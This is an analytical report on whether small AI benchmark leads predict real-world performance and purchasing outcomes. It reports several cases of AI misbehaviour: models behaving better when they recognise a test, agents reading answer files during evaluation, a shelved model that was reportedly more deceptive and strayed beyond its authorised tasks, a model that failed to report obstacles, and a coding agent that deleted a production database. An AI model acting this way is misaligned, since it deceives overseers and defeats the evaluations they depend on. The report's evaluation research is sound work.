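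Subtracting ability from a safety score would not solve the problem, because ability can make the assistant safer for residents, for example if better reading prevents wrong advice about benefits. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a test good. A test that produced random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

In the 53-model study, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer who makes a model more cautious can therefore gain a few points on a refusal test but lose them on a test of over-refusal.

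### When equal leads prevent different amounts of harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels they used. The benchmarks usually gave no confidence intervals.

A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests appear in records of real conversations. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old model. The last two columns show the results of applying their formula to their published rates.

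| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Not refused, per million | Change from one more point of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 | 5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 | 14 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,500 | 79 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,000 | 593 |

The paper reports different results for the last two types, about 11,500 and 1,200 per million, which don't follow from its own rates. With either set of figures, a one-point lead on sexual content affects more than a hundred times as many requests as a one-point lead on self-harm. The lead on sexual content doesn't necessarily matter more, because one bad answer about self-harm may lead to a death. A benchmark that averages the two types gives a point on each the same weight, which a buyer has no reason to accept.

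The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the test prompts. Checking this would require comparing its refusal rate on the test with its refusal rate after deployment.

### Safety tests as screens

The council has a much stronger case for using these tests to reject clearly unsafe systems. Li and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 completed 74% of the harmful AgentHarm tasks, while the next worst model completed 20%. With 50 tasks per model, the 95% intervals were 60% to 84% and 11% to 33%, so luck can't explain the gap. On InjecAgent, Llama 4 Maverick followed 42% of the planted instructions, and no other model followed more than 2%. Neither result depends on the doubtful AgentDojo scores. The models at the top and bottom of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's ranking also kept their positions under four quite different scorers.

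A test meant only to reject systems with unusually high failure rates needs few prompts. If the council rejects any system that fails more than ten of 50 prompts, a system with a true failure rate of 40% will pass about twice in 1,000 tests, and one with a true rate of 10% will be rejected about 1% of the time. But 50 prompts are too few to choose reliably between systems with failure rates of 4% and 6%, because the safer one would score better only about six times in ten.

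A screen needs several different tests, because a system can do unusually badly on one and well on another. Llama 4 Maverick, the worst model on InjecAgent, had the second-lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench. The council would also have to check that each scorer still works on current models. A test can't distinguish between candidates if it rejects all of them, as the ForbiddenQuestions scorer would, or none of them.

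Passing such a screen is weaker evidence than failing it. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks that researchers had already defined, usually with a fixed set of prompts. A system with a new kind of weakness could pass all of them.

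## Comparisons of test scores with performance in use

A two-point lead on a test helps a buyer only if the leading system also does better work after the purchase. To check this, researchers have to measure the same systems again with a slower method closer to the real job, such as repeated runs under changing conditions, expert review or a field trial. The results are evidence about the test's validity. They can show whether a measured gap stays the same, shrinks or reverses in use, but they don't measure the winner's curse or the all-or-nothing effect.

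Scores can be lower in use than on a test even when the gap between systems stays the same. If the council's systems A and B score 81% and 79% on the test but answer only 61% and 59% of residents' questions correctly, the test overstated the accuracy of both, but the council still chose the better system. It chose the worse one if they answer 61% and 66% correctly. Most published comparisons report how far scores fall, but few have enough data to show what happens to a small gap.

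### Twelve measures of system reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of system reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
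| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether they use them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost and time are from run to run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same, when data formats and names change |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same, when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
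| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions, with the Brier score alone representing predictability:

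$$R = \frac{R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{robustness}} + R_{\text{predictability}}}{3}$$

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide the failures of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 general-assistance tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench whose answer keys other researchers had checked. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated tool failures. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a judge model checked whether it had broken any rules.

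Accuracy rose steadily over two years, but reliability rose only moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved the most, while outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, publishes the scores for each agent. These are the six most reliable, in order of accuracy:

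| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Tasks with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 99% |
| 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 97% |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 94% |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98% |
| 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 96% |
| 66.5% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 96% |

Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across all 15 agents, but only about 0.34 among these six. A large lead in accuracy therefore usually comes with higher reliability, but a small lead is only weakly related to it. The most reliable agent trails the most accurate one by more than five points in accuracy. Two agents with accuracies of 80.0% and 79.0% broke rules in about 1% and 6% of tasks, respectively.

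Some of these differences may be luck, since there were few tasks and a judge model decided what counted as a violation. The tracker's table gives no error bars, although *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against relying on scores alone when models are only a few points apart.

#### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

In the tracker's data, a ten-point increase in accuracy is associated with an increase of only about 0.03 in overall reliability. Reliability lags accuracy by less than these raw numbers suggest, because even the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.69 on reliability, which leaves less room for improvement. The most accurate agent closes about three quarters of the gap between that agent's accuracy and a perfect score, and about half of the corresponding gap in reliability.

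Part of the relationship between the two is also built into the metrics. Suppose an agent has no idea which tasks it will fail, but always states its true average success rate $p$ as its confidence. Its Brier score is then

$$1 - p(1-p)$$

which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. Greater accuracy therefore raises the reliability score of an agent that has learned nothing about its own limits. The three agents with accuracy near 80% had Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, so their confidence ratings were less useful than the same well-chosen number every time.

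Outcome consistency has a different weakness, which is that an agent can score well by always failing. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on it, while the agent with 66.5% accuracy scores 0.69. A buyer will learn more from the separate metrics than from the average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar set of metrics for financial firms and keeps them separate for reporting. Pan and colleagues add two more dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

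The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, so a task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36 instead of 0.

None of this measures performance in the field. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics would have given early warning of known failures, such as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database. But they matched the metrics to these failures after the failures had happened. To show that the metrics predict incidents, someone would have to score a group of products first and then count the incidents that follow.

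### Near-tied agents on new tasks

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied what happens when the best agents all score close to 100%. They corrected the faulty tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, and added new tasks. On the resulting 39 tasks, one agent succeeded on all of them and five others failed only one each.

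Twelve of the agents, all in the same scaffold, also attempted 19 tasks of the same kind, mostly from fields that the first set didn't cover, such as physics and engineering. All 12 did well again, but in a different order, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is almost exactly zero. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the first 39 tasks and all of the next 19, while one configuration of GPT-5.4 solved 38 of the first set and only 16 of the second.

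Luck could easily produce this result, because each failure on the second set lowers the score by more than five points. Even so, a buyer could tell from the first set that all the agents were capable, but not which one would do best on the second.

In five more runs of each of five agents, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and none could tell its successes from its failures better than by guessing.

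### Code that passes the tests

On SWE-bench Verified, a program runs tests on each patch (a proposed code change). In a real project, a maintainer also has to decide whether to accept it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

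They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the models' results so that 68% counts as 100%. On that scale, the models' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below their test score. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

For a buyer choosing between models, the differences among them matter more than the average drop:

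| Model | Tasks passed, of 95 | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Lowest number of passes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |

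The largest gap, 21 tasks, also appeared in the review. The nine-task gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 almost disappeared, because many of the extra patches that passed the tests had poor code quality. The last three models scored within three tasks of each other on the benchmark but differed noticeably in quality, which would matter to a software team.

The study is too small to show whether the three-task gap carries over to acceptance rates. With about 60 reviewed patches per model, and about half accepted, the difference between two models' acceptance rates has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Each model also had only one attempt at a patch, while a human developer can usually revise one after feedback. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The newest model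 tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

### Requests from real users

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial research assistant, including the attached files. Three judge models scored the results out of 10, with 8 meaning that a scientist would accept the work after minor edits.

The three judges broadly agreed on the order of the models but disagreed about which came first and how good the work was. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, with an interval from 7.80 to 8.23, but two of the judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models reached 8, so a pass mark of 8 would have approved different models under different judges.

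These requests are closer to real use than most benchmark questions, but the test leaves out much of the job. No scientist graded the work, and the models could not ask follow-up questions or use the company's own tools. The researchers also dropped any request that one of the nine models failed to complete, sometimes because the model had refused it. This made the averages comparable but left out differences in how often models fail or refuse requests, which could matter to a buyer. Like the tracker, the study distinguishes models that are far apart but not the leading models from each other.

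### Trials with people, and deployments

Randomized trials give the strongest evidence about usefulness, but the available ones compare people who have AI with people who don't. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small trial in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. Those with an AI agent took less than half as long. The true time saving was probably larger, since a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit unfinished. In a trial published in 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

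The two trials used different tasks and different generations of AI, so their results don't contradict each other. They show that a respectable benchmark score doesn't guarantee a benefit to the user. Neither trial can show whether a model with a slightly higher score would have helped slightly more, because both compared using AI with not using it.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. A widely used sepsis-warning model from the health-software company Epic had done well in internal validation, but in practice it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Some systems helped students finish their work without improving what they remembered later. Other systems had good average scores but failed particular groups.

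Mondal and Bhardwaj call the problem systematic. Their cases show that it occurs in many fields, but because all of them are failures, they can't show how often a good score is misleading. Several cases, including the sepsis model, also involve older prediction systems that work very differently from a chatbot. Each case follows only one system from test to use. If every rival's performance had dropped as far, the system with the highest test score would still have been the best choice.

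In mental health care, evidence of how chatbots perform in use is becoming rarer. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that half of the studies of older, rule-based chatbots tested whether patients got better, compared with 16% of the studies of chatbots built on language models. The paper also describes models that were trained to refuse many requests and then often missed factual errors in clinical documents. A buyer who compared refusal rates would not learn which system was better at catching errors such as a wrong dose.

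### RehearsalBench: a high correlation and its limits

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) reports the most favourable result. It asked models to manage simulated bank call centres and forecast the effects of changes such as moving staff to the evening or adding an AI voice agent. Each forecast included a range that should contain the true effect 80% of the time. The score rewards narrow ranges but penalises those that miss the true effect.

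They then gave 12 models disguised descriptions of 33 real changes in organisations, including software teams that adopted AI assistants and government call centres. Each model forecast the effects, and the researchers compared the forecasts with what had happened. The models' rankings on the simulated banks and on the real changes had a correlation of 0.92 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.92).

The benchmark identified the better forecaster in 89% of the 66 possible pairs of models. Other methods a buyer might use were much less accurate. Choosing the more expensive model would have been right in 67% of pairs, and choosing the model ranked higher on LMArena's leaderboard would have been right in 60% of the pairs the leaderboard covered.

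The mistakes were all between models close to each other in the ranking. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, so the other four were in the middle of both. The benchmark therefore ordered every pair of models from different groups correctly, which accounts for 47 of the 66 pairs. It must have ordered about 59 pairs correctly in total, including only about 12 of the 19 pairs within a group, or 63%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved the furthest, from second place to fifth.

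The 63% is rough, partly because the groups became visible only after the comparison. But it fits the theory that a correlation across a wide range of systems is weak evidence of how the finalists rank. The real changes also separated the models only weakly (p = 0.07 in a test for any difference among the models), so even the "true" order within each group is uncertain.

The 0.92 correlation warrants caution for other reasons too. Two of the 33 changes came from a bank whose records the researchers had also used to check their simulator. Without those two, the correlation falls to 0.73. The researchers chose the final 33 changes after seeing the benchmark results, though they had fixed the criteria for agreement in advance. Some of the agreement may also reflect how well the models estimate their own uncertainty, which a manager may value less than an accurate estimate of the effect.

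The models only forecast changes that other people had already made, and no organisation used the models in its work and compared the results. Within the simulation, good forecasts did not always lead to good plans. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 had similar forecasting scores (59% and 62%), but their plans differed much more in value. Haiku's plans were worth at least 5% of the banks' costs on average, and Luna's were worth 0.7%.

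### When a system recognises the test

All these comparisons become harder to interpret if a system can tell that it is taking a test, as newer models more often can. Suppose that a system gives an unsafe answer to a fraction $u$ of real requests of a certain kind. It recognises a fraction $a$ of the test prompts as a test and behaves perfectly on those. If it behaves normally on the rest, its measured failure rate is

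$$(1-a)\,u$$

If system A fails on 6% of such requests but recognises half of the test prompts and passes those, its measured failure rate will be 3%. If B fails on 4% and recognises none of the prompts, its measured rate will be 4%. A then looks safer, although its real failure rate is two points higher than B's. This error is systematic, so a longer test would only make the council more confident in the wrong choice.

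If both systems recognised half of the prompts as tests, their measured rates would be 3% and 2%. Both would look safer than they are and the gap would halve, but B would still come first. The test is most likely to rank the systems wrongly when one recognises tests more often than the other, or changes its behaviour more when it does. A new version of a model can also seem to improve for this reason. If the true failure rate stays at 5% while the share of prompts the model recognises as tests rises from 20% to 60%, the measured rate falls from 4% to 2%.

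Recognizing a test does no harm if the system behaves the same way regardless. The formula also assumes that a system never mistakes real use for a test. That error could make it more careful in use as well. Measuring $a$ and $u$ would require records of how the system behaves with real users, and a buyer without those records can't correct the score.

A test's setup can also reveal which benchmark is being run, or even the answers. When the Princeton team audited its setup for GAIA, it found that some folder names included the benchmark's name. Agents could also open a file containing the correct answer, and in many cases they went straight to a website that listed the answers. The team fixed these faults before publishing the final results. Until then, an agent could have gained accuracy by being better at finding the answers rather than at doing the tasks.

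Siddiqui and Perera had a similar problem with their real changes. At least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 changes they first considered, so they disguised most of them more heavily. They also asked each model directly about the outcomes, and excluded 29 combinations of model and change where the model already seemed to have information about the result.

### The study that nobody has run

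A direct test of the council's problem would compare how systems that nearly tie on a benchmark perform at work under matched conditions. None of the studies above does this. METR's comparison of three nearly tied models comes closest, but the maintainers reviewed code written for old tasks in private copies of the projects, and no team depended on the code.

The council could run a small version itself by sending each resident's question at random to A or B and having specialists check the answers without knowing which system wrote them. If A is right 81% of the time and B 79%, the council would need about 6,300 checked answers from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40,000 questions a year, collecting them would take just under four months. If the gap shrinks to half a percentage point in use, the council would need about 100,000 answers from each system, which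 would take five years. Both systems would be obsolete long before then.

Even a clear result would apply only to A and B. Researchers would need many such pairs to find out whether narrow leads on a test generally predict better performance in use. If the narrow leader were the better system in use 65% of the time, they would need about 85 independent pairs to reliably distinguish this rate from 50%, even if they knew the field result for every pair exactly.

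Medicine has institutions for collecting this kind of evidence. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes how drugs go through trials in stages, and how doctors and manufacturers must report harm to regulators after approval. In one case, a US database of medical device problems revealed failures that depended on patients' race, and the health department then changed its guidance on who should take part in earlier tests. AI has no comparable system yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to show how well current practices reduce risk. Researchers who wanted to track how near-tied systems perform in use would therefore have to collect most of the data themselves.

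## Purchases, market shares and access decisions: what small gaps lead to

Records of real choices are mixed evidence that small gaps have all-or-nothing effects. Individual firms give most of their business to one model, but buyers as a whole don't rush to whichever model scores highest. No public record seems to show that a gap of a point or two decided a large contract or a release.

### The price of a two-point lead

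Public tenders often combine marks for quality with marks for price. Suppose the council gives 60 marks for quality and 40 for price, with full marks for the best bid on each and proportionate marks for the rest. System A scored 81% on the test and gets 60 marks for quality. B scored 79% and gets 58.5. If the prices are equal, A wins the whole contract by 1.5 marks, but B wins if it is about 4% cheaper.

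That figure depends on the scale. If the council awards the quality marks by counting wrong answers, 95 against B's 105, B gets only 54.3 marks and has to be more than 14% cheaper to win. The change of scale nearly quadruples the discount B needs, although neither system's answers have changed.

Tender records could show how often AI bids are close enough for a small difference in test scores to matter, but nobody seems to have collected the records and scores together. The best substitute is data on which models firms use.

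### Turnover among the leaders

Demand is easiest to study where customers pay by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two such services, OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models through one interface. Azure is a cloud service whose customers probably include more established firms. The paper compares the models' abilities using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combined eight benchmarks into a score out of 100.

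The leading models lost their positions quickly. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February. They had about 30% of usage in September and about 60% in December. The leading developers also changed places. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's reached just over 40% by midyear. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast programming model.

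We would expect quick adoption if customers followed the rankings. But the turnover also means that a position won by a small lead may last only a few months. Over 2025, the score of the model handling the median token rose from 30 to 44, a little over a point a month. At that rate, a two-point lead equalled about seven weeks of ordinary progress. OpenRouter's customers can switch models the same day, but a council that signs a three-year contract may have to keep its model long after the lead stops mattering.

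### Most usage goes to models below the top

About 90% of the usage went to models that scored about 60 or less, even though the highest available score was above 70 in December 2025. This implies that customers don't simply want the top scorer. The figures leave out models without an index score, which accounted for only about an eighth of the tokens.

Customers also favored different models for different jobs. No model led in all 12 uses that OpenRouter tracks, such as programming, law and marketing. Google's models led in just over half of them, while Anthropic's led in programming until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Models used for programming had an average score of 51, compared with 32 for translation.

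Translation was also the most concentrated use. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

With shares in per cent, a monopoly has an index of 10,000. Translation had an index of nearly 8,000, equivalent to two suppliers splitting the market 89% to 11%. It came closest to winner-takes-all, even though its models had the lowest scores and its customers paid only $0.17 per million input tokens. Something other than a lead on the benchmarks must have made the market so concentrated.

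Prices were also only loosely related to scores. One extra point on the index was associated with a price about 4% higher, but prices for models with the same score could differ by up to a factor of 100. Open-source models cost nearly 90% less than closed ones with the same score, yet their share of usage fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may worry about privacy, support or the developer's reputation.

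Usage responded gradually to price, even when the products were nearly identical. Several companies host the same open-source models at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% lower price was associated with about 12% more usage. The response would have been much larger if everyone had picked the cheapest host. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the host, so the estimate doesn't measure customer preferences alone. Still, if a clear price advantage on the same model doesn't capture the whole market, a one-point benchmark lead probably won't either.

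### A 12-point lead that did not win at once

In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode. Gemini was also cheaper, at $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. Yet Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that Claude kept a larger share of usage on OpenRouter and was the most popular model in two large coding apps. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, that customers may have liked the brand, or that coding tools may have worked better with it.

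The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini because its first version on OpenRouter limited how many requests a developer could make, and Fradkin's data stop on 11 April, less than three weeks after the launch. In the longer series, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share over time while demand for Claude 3.7 flattened. The benchmark lead may therefore have mattered, but gradually, with no sudden jump when the full version came out.

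Anthropic's own launches had a much sharper effect, mostly on usage of its own models. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. These customers apparently saw the new version as a replacement for the old one but not for rivals' models. A launch also brings publicity and new features, so before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of a higher score.

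The data also don't record which scores customers had seen. Nearly half of OpenRouter's recent usage was for programming, and many of its customers are young software firms that can easily switch models. A council with a procurement department, a fixed budget and no staff to run tests may rely on published scores much more than these firms do.

### Each firm picks one model, but firms pick differently

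In Azure's data, which follow individual firms, the choice looks much closer to all-or-nothing. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms used a single model in a given month, down from more than three quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used several models gave more than 90% of their usage to one. Demirer and colleagues think most of these firms were trying out the other models rather than dividing their work. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so many firms were choosing between products from the same developer.

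A market can split fairly evenly even if every buyer picks only one system. Suppose A leads B by $d$ points on a benchmark. Each buyer also has reasons of its own to prefer one system, such as the software it already uses, and these are worth some number of benchmark points. If that number is normally distributed across buyers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$, and each buyer gives all its business to the system it likes better overall, A's market share is

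$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of buyers' other reasons | A's market share with a two-point lead |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% |
| 2 points | 84% |
| 5 points | 66% |
| 10 points | 58% |
| 20 points | 54% |

A developer with a two-point lead wins the whole market only if buyers care about nothing but the score. We can't estimate $s$ from the usage data, but the variety of leading models suggests that $s$ is large compared with the gaps between the best models. So there is good evidence that a single firm divides its spending in an all-or-nothing way, but much less that small benchmark gaps give one developer the whole market.

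### How people describe their own decisions

Usage data show what firms chose but not why. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the US who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

All of them used scores to compare models, but a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good one was to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. An engineer in research said a very bad result could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project. Both accounts make sense if large shortfalls stop projects but small leads have little effect on decisions. Safety tests also work best for screening out very bad systems.

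Academic publishing seems to be different. One team leader said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. If reviewers apply that rule, a lead of one task could decide whether a paper is published, and researchers would have a strong reason to announce records as small as the ones on SWE-bench Verified. But this is one person's description, and the interviews don't include data on reviewers' decisions.

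A scientist at a company described late nights before a release when the scores were disappointing and the team tried to "slip in another checkpoint", meaning another saved version of the model. If the team released whichever checkpoint scored best, the winner's curse would inflate its score, as with private testing on Chatbot Arena.

Published safety benchmarks may matter even less. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built such benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. Those in industry said their companies based important decisions on internal evaluations, which drew on user feedback, logs of real use and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Several of the five didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One thought companies often developed and promoted safety benchmarks for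 publicity, because a bad score had no clear consequences.

Both groups are small, and the researchers found many of the participants through their own contacts and social media. People may also like to think that they look beyond the headline score. An internal test can have as much random error as a public one, so a company that ignores leaderboards could still let a two-point gap decide a release, and outsiders would not be able to tell. Neither study recorded the size of the score gaps in actual decisions.

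### One buyer for many US agencies

When one organisation chooses for all buyers, differences between them no longer protect the runner-up. In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA) provides central purchasing for the federal government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI systems for free. GSA says agencies can use it to measure performance and compare systems' strengths and limitations before deciding what to buy.

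In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests leading models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate performance and security in agencies' actual work. It will also help produce guidelines for tests before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. Neither announcement sets a pass mark or gives a rule for choosing between systems with similar scores.

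Tests based on agencies' own work should be more valid than a general benchmark. But if dozens of agencies used the same results, a faulty question or a lucky run could push all of them towards the same supplier. This risk is plausible, but no published purchasing records show it happening.

#### Testing rights without a pass mark

GSA has also written a contract clause for AI purchases. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government test a supplier's system at any time "using its own benchmarks", which it didn't have to disclose. The draft set no minimum score, but it let the government suspend the system until the supplier had dealt with any performance problems.

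GSA published a second draft in June and took comments until August. The final version took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "deviation" from existing regulations, which let GSA use it before formal rulemaking. It covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Under the final terms quoted by the journalist Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing, and may suspend its use "at any time". These terms contain no numerical cut-off either.

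A system therefore can't fail these terms by scoring just below a published number. But an official could suspend a system after a small drop on a government test. If the benchmarks were secret, as the March draft allowed, the supplier couldn't check whether the drop was within the margin of error.

Suppliers have a similar problem with their own tests. The final clause requires them to tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a system materially more biased, less safe or less truthful, or that degrades its performance. On a test as noisy as SWE-bench Verified, an unchanged system will score at least two points lower on a rerun about one time in six. A supplier that reports every such drop will send many false alarms, but it may miss a real decline if it ignores them all.

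It is also unclear what some of the tests would measure. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Scorers who define it differently could rank the same models differently, as they did on the council's safety test.

The strictest cut-off in the March draft was a ban on foreign AI systems, which would have made a foreign model ineligible even if it came first on every benchmark. The final clause still has requirements on foreign control, though contractors don't have to pass them on to the makers of fully open models. Commercial terms may exclude suppliers too. In August, companies warned that the draft might force them to seek government work outside GSA (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,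 comments show*). Rules like these could determine which models agencies can buy before anyone compares their scores.

Some AI laws set numerical thresholds, but these may not be based on test scores. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A developer just above that threshold faces extra duties, regardless of how well the model did in tests.

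### Decisions to release or restrict a model

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer halting a release because of test results. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

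This was an all-or-nothing decision, since the public got no access to the model. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the scores or the standard they fell short of, so the model may have missed by a wide margin or a narrow one. Judging only from press reports, the problems sound like a general pattern of bad behaviour rather than a narrow miss.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in mid-November. In its announcement, OpenAI said the new model scored about the same as the earlier one on most alignment tests, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI also said that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced the problem. So the company doesn't appear to block a model for every score that gets worse. It must weigh the results in some way, but outsiders can't see how close a model can come to being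 rejected.

Some of the gaps CAISI has published are very large. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Chance could not plausibly explain differences this large, although another scorer might have produced different percentages.

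A buyer could reasonably reject a system on that evidence, but the comparison was not a ban. Reuters had also reported in March 2025, six months before CAISI published its results, that parts of the US Commerce Department had barred DeepSeek from government devices. Neither case shows that access to a model depended on a small gap, because the size of the gap is unknown in OpenAI's case and was very large in CAISI's.

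### Restaurants just above and below a half star

A direct test of the all-or-nothing effect would compare models that are almost equally good but get different ranks or labels by chance. Nobody seems to have run such a test for AI, but the economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder ran one for restaurants in *Learning from the Crowd* (2012).

The review site Yelp rounded each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star. A restaurant with an average of 3.24 showed three stars, and one with 3.26 showed three and a half, although diners had rated them almost identically. Anderson and Magruder compared San Francisco restaurants on either side of these cut-offs and checked how often their evening tables were fully booked. An extra half star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of about 50%. The researchers also looked for signs that restaurants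 had manipulated their ratings to get over a cut-off, and found none that could explain the result.

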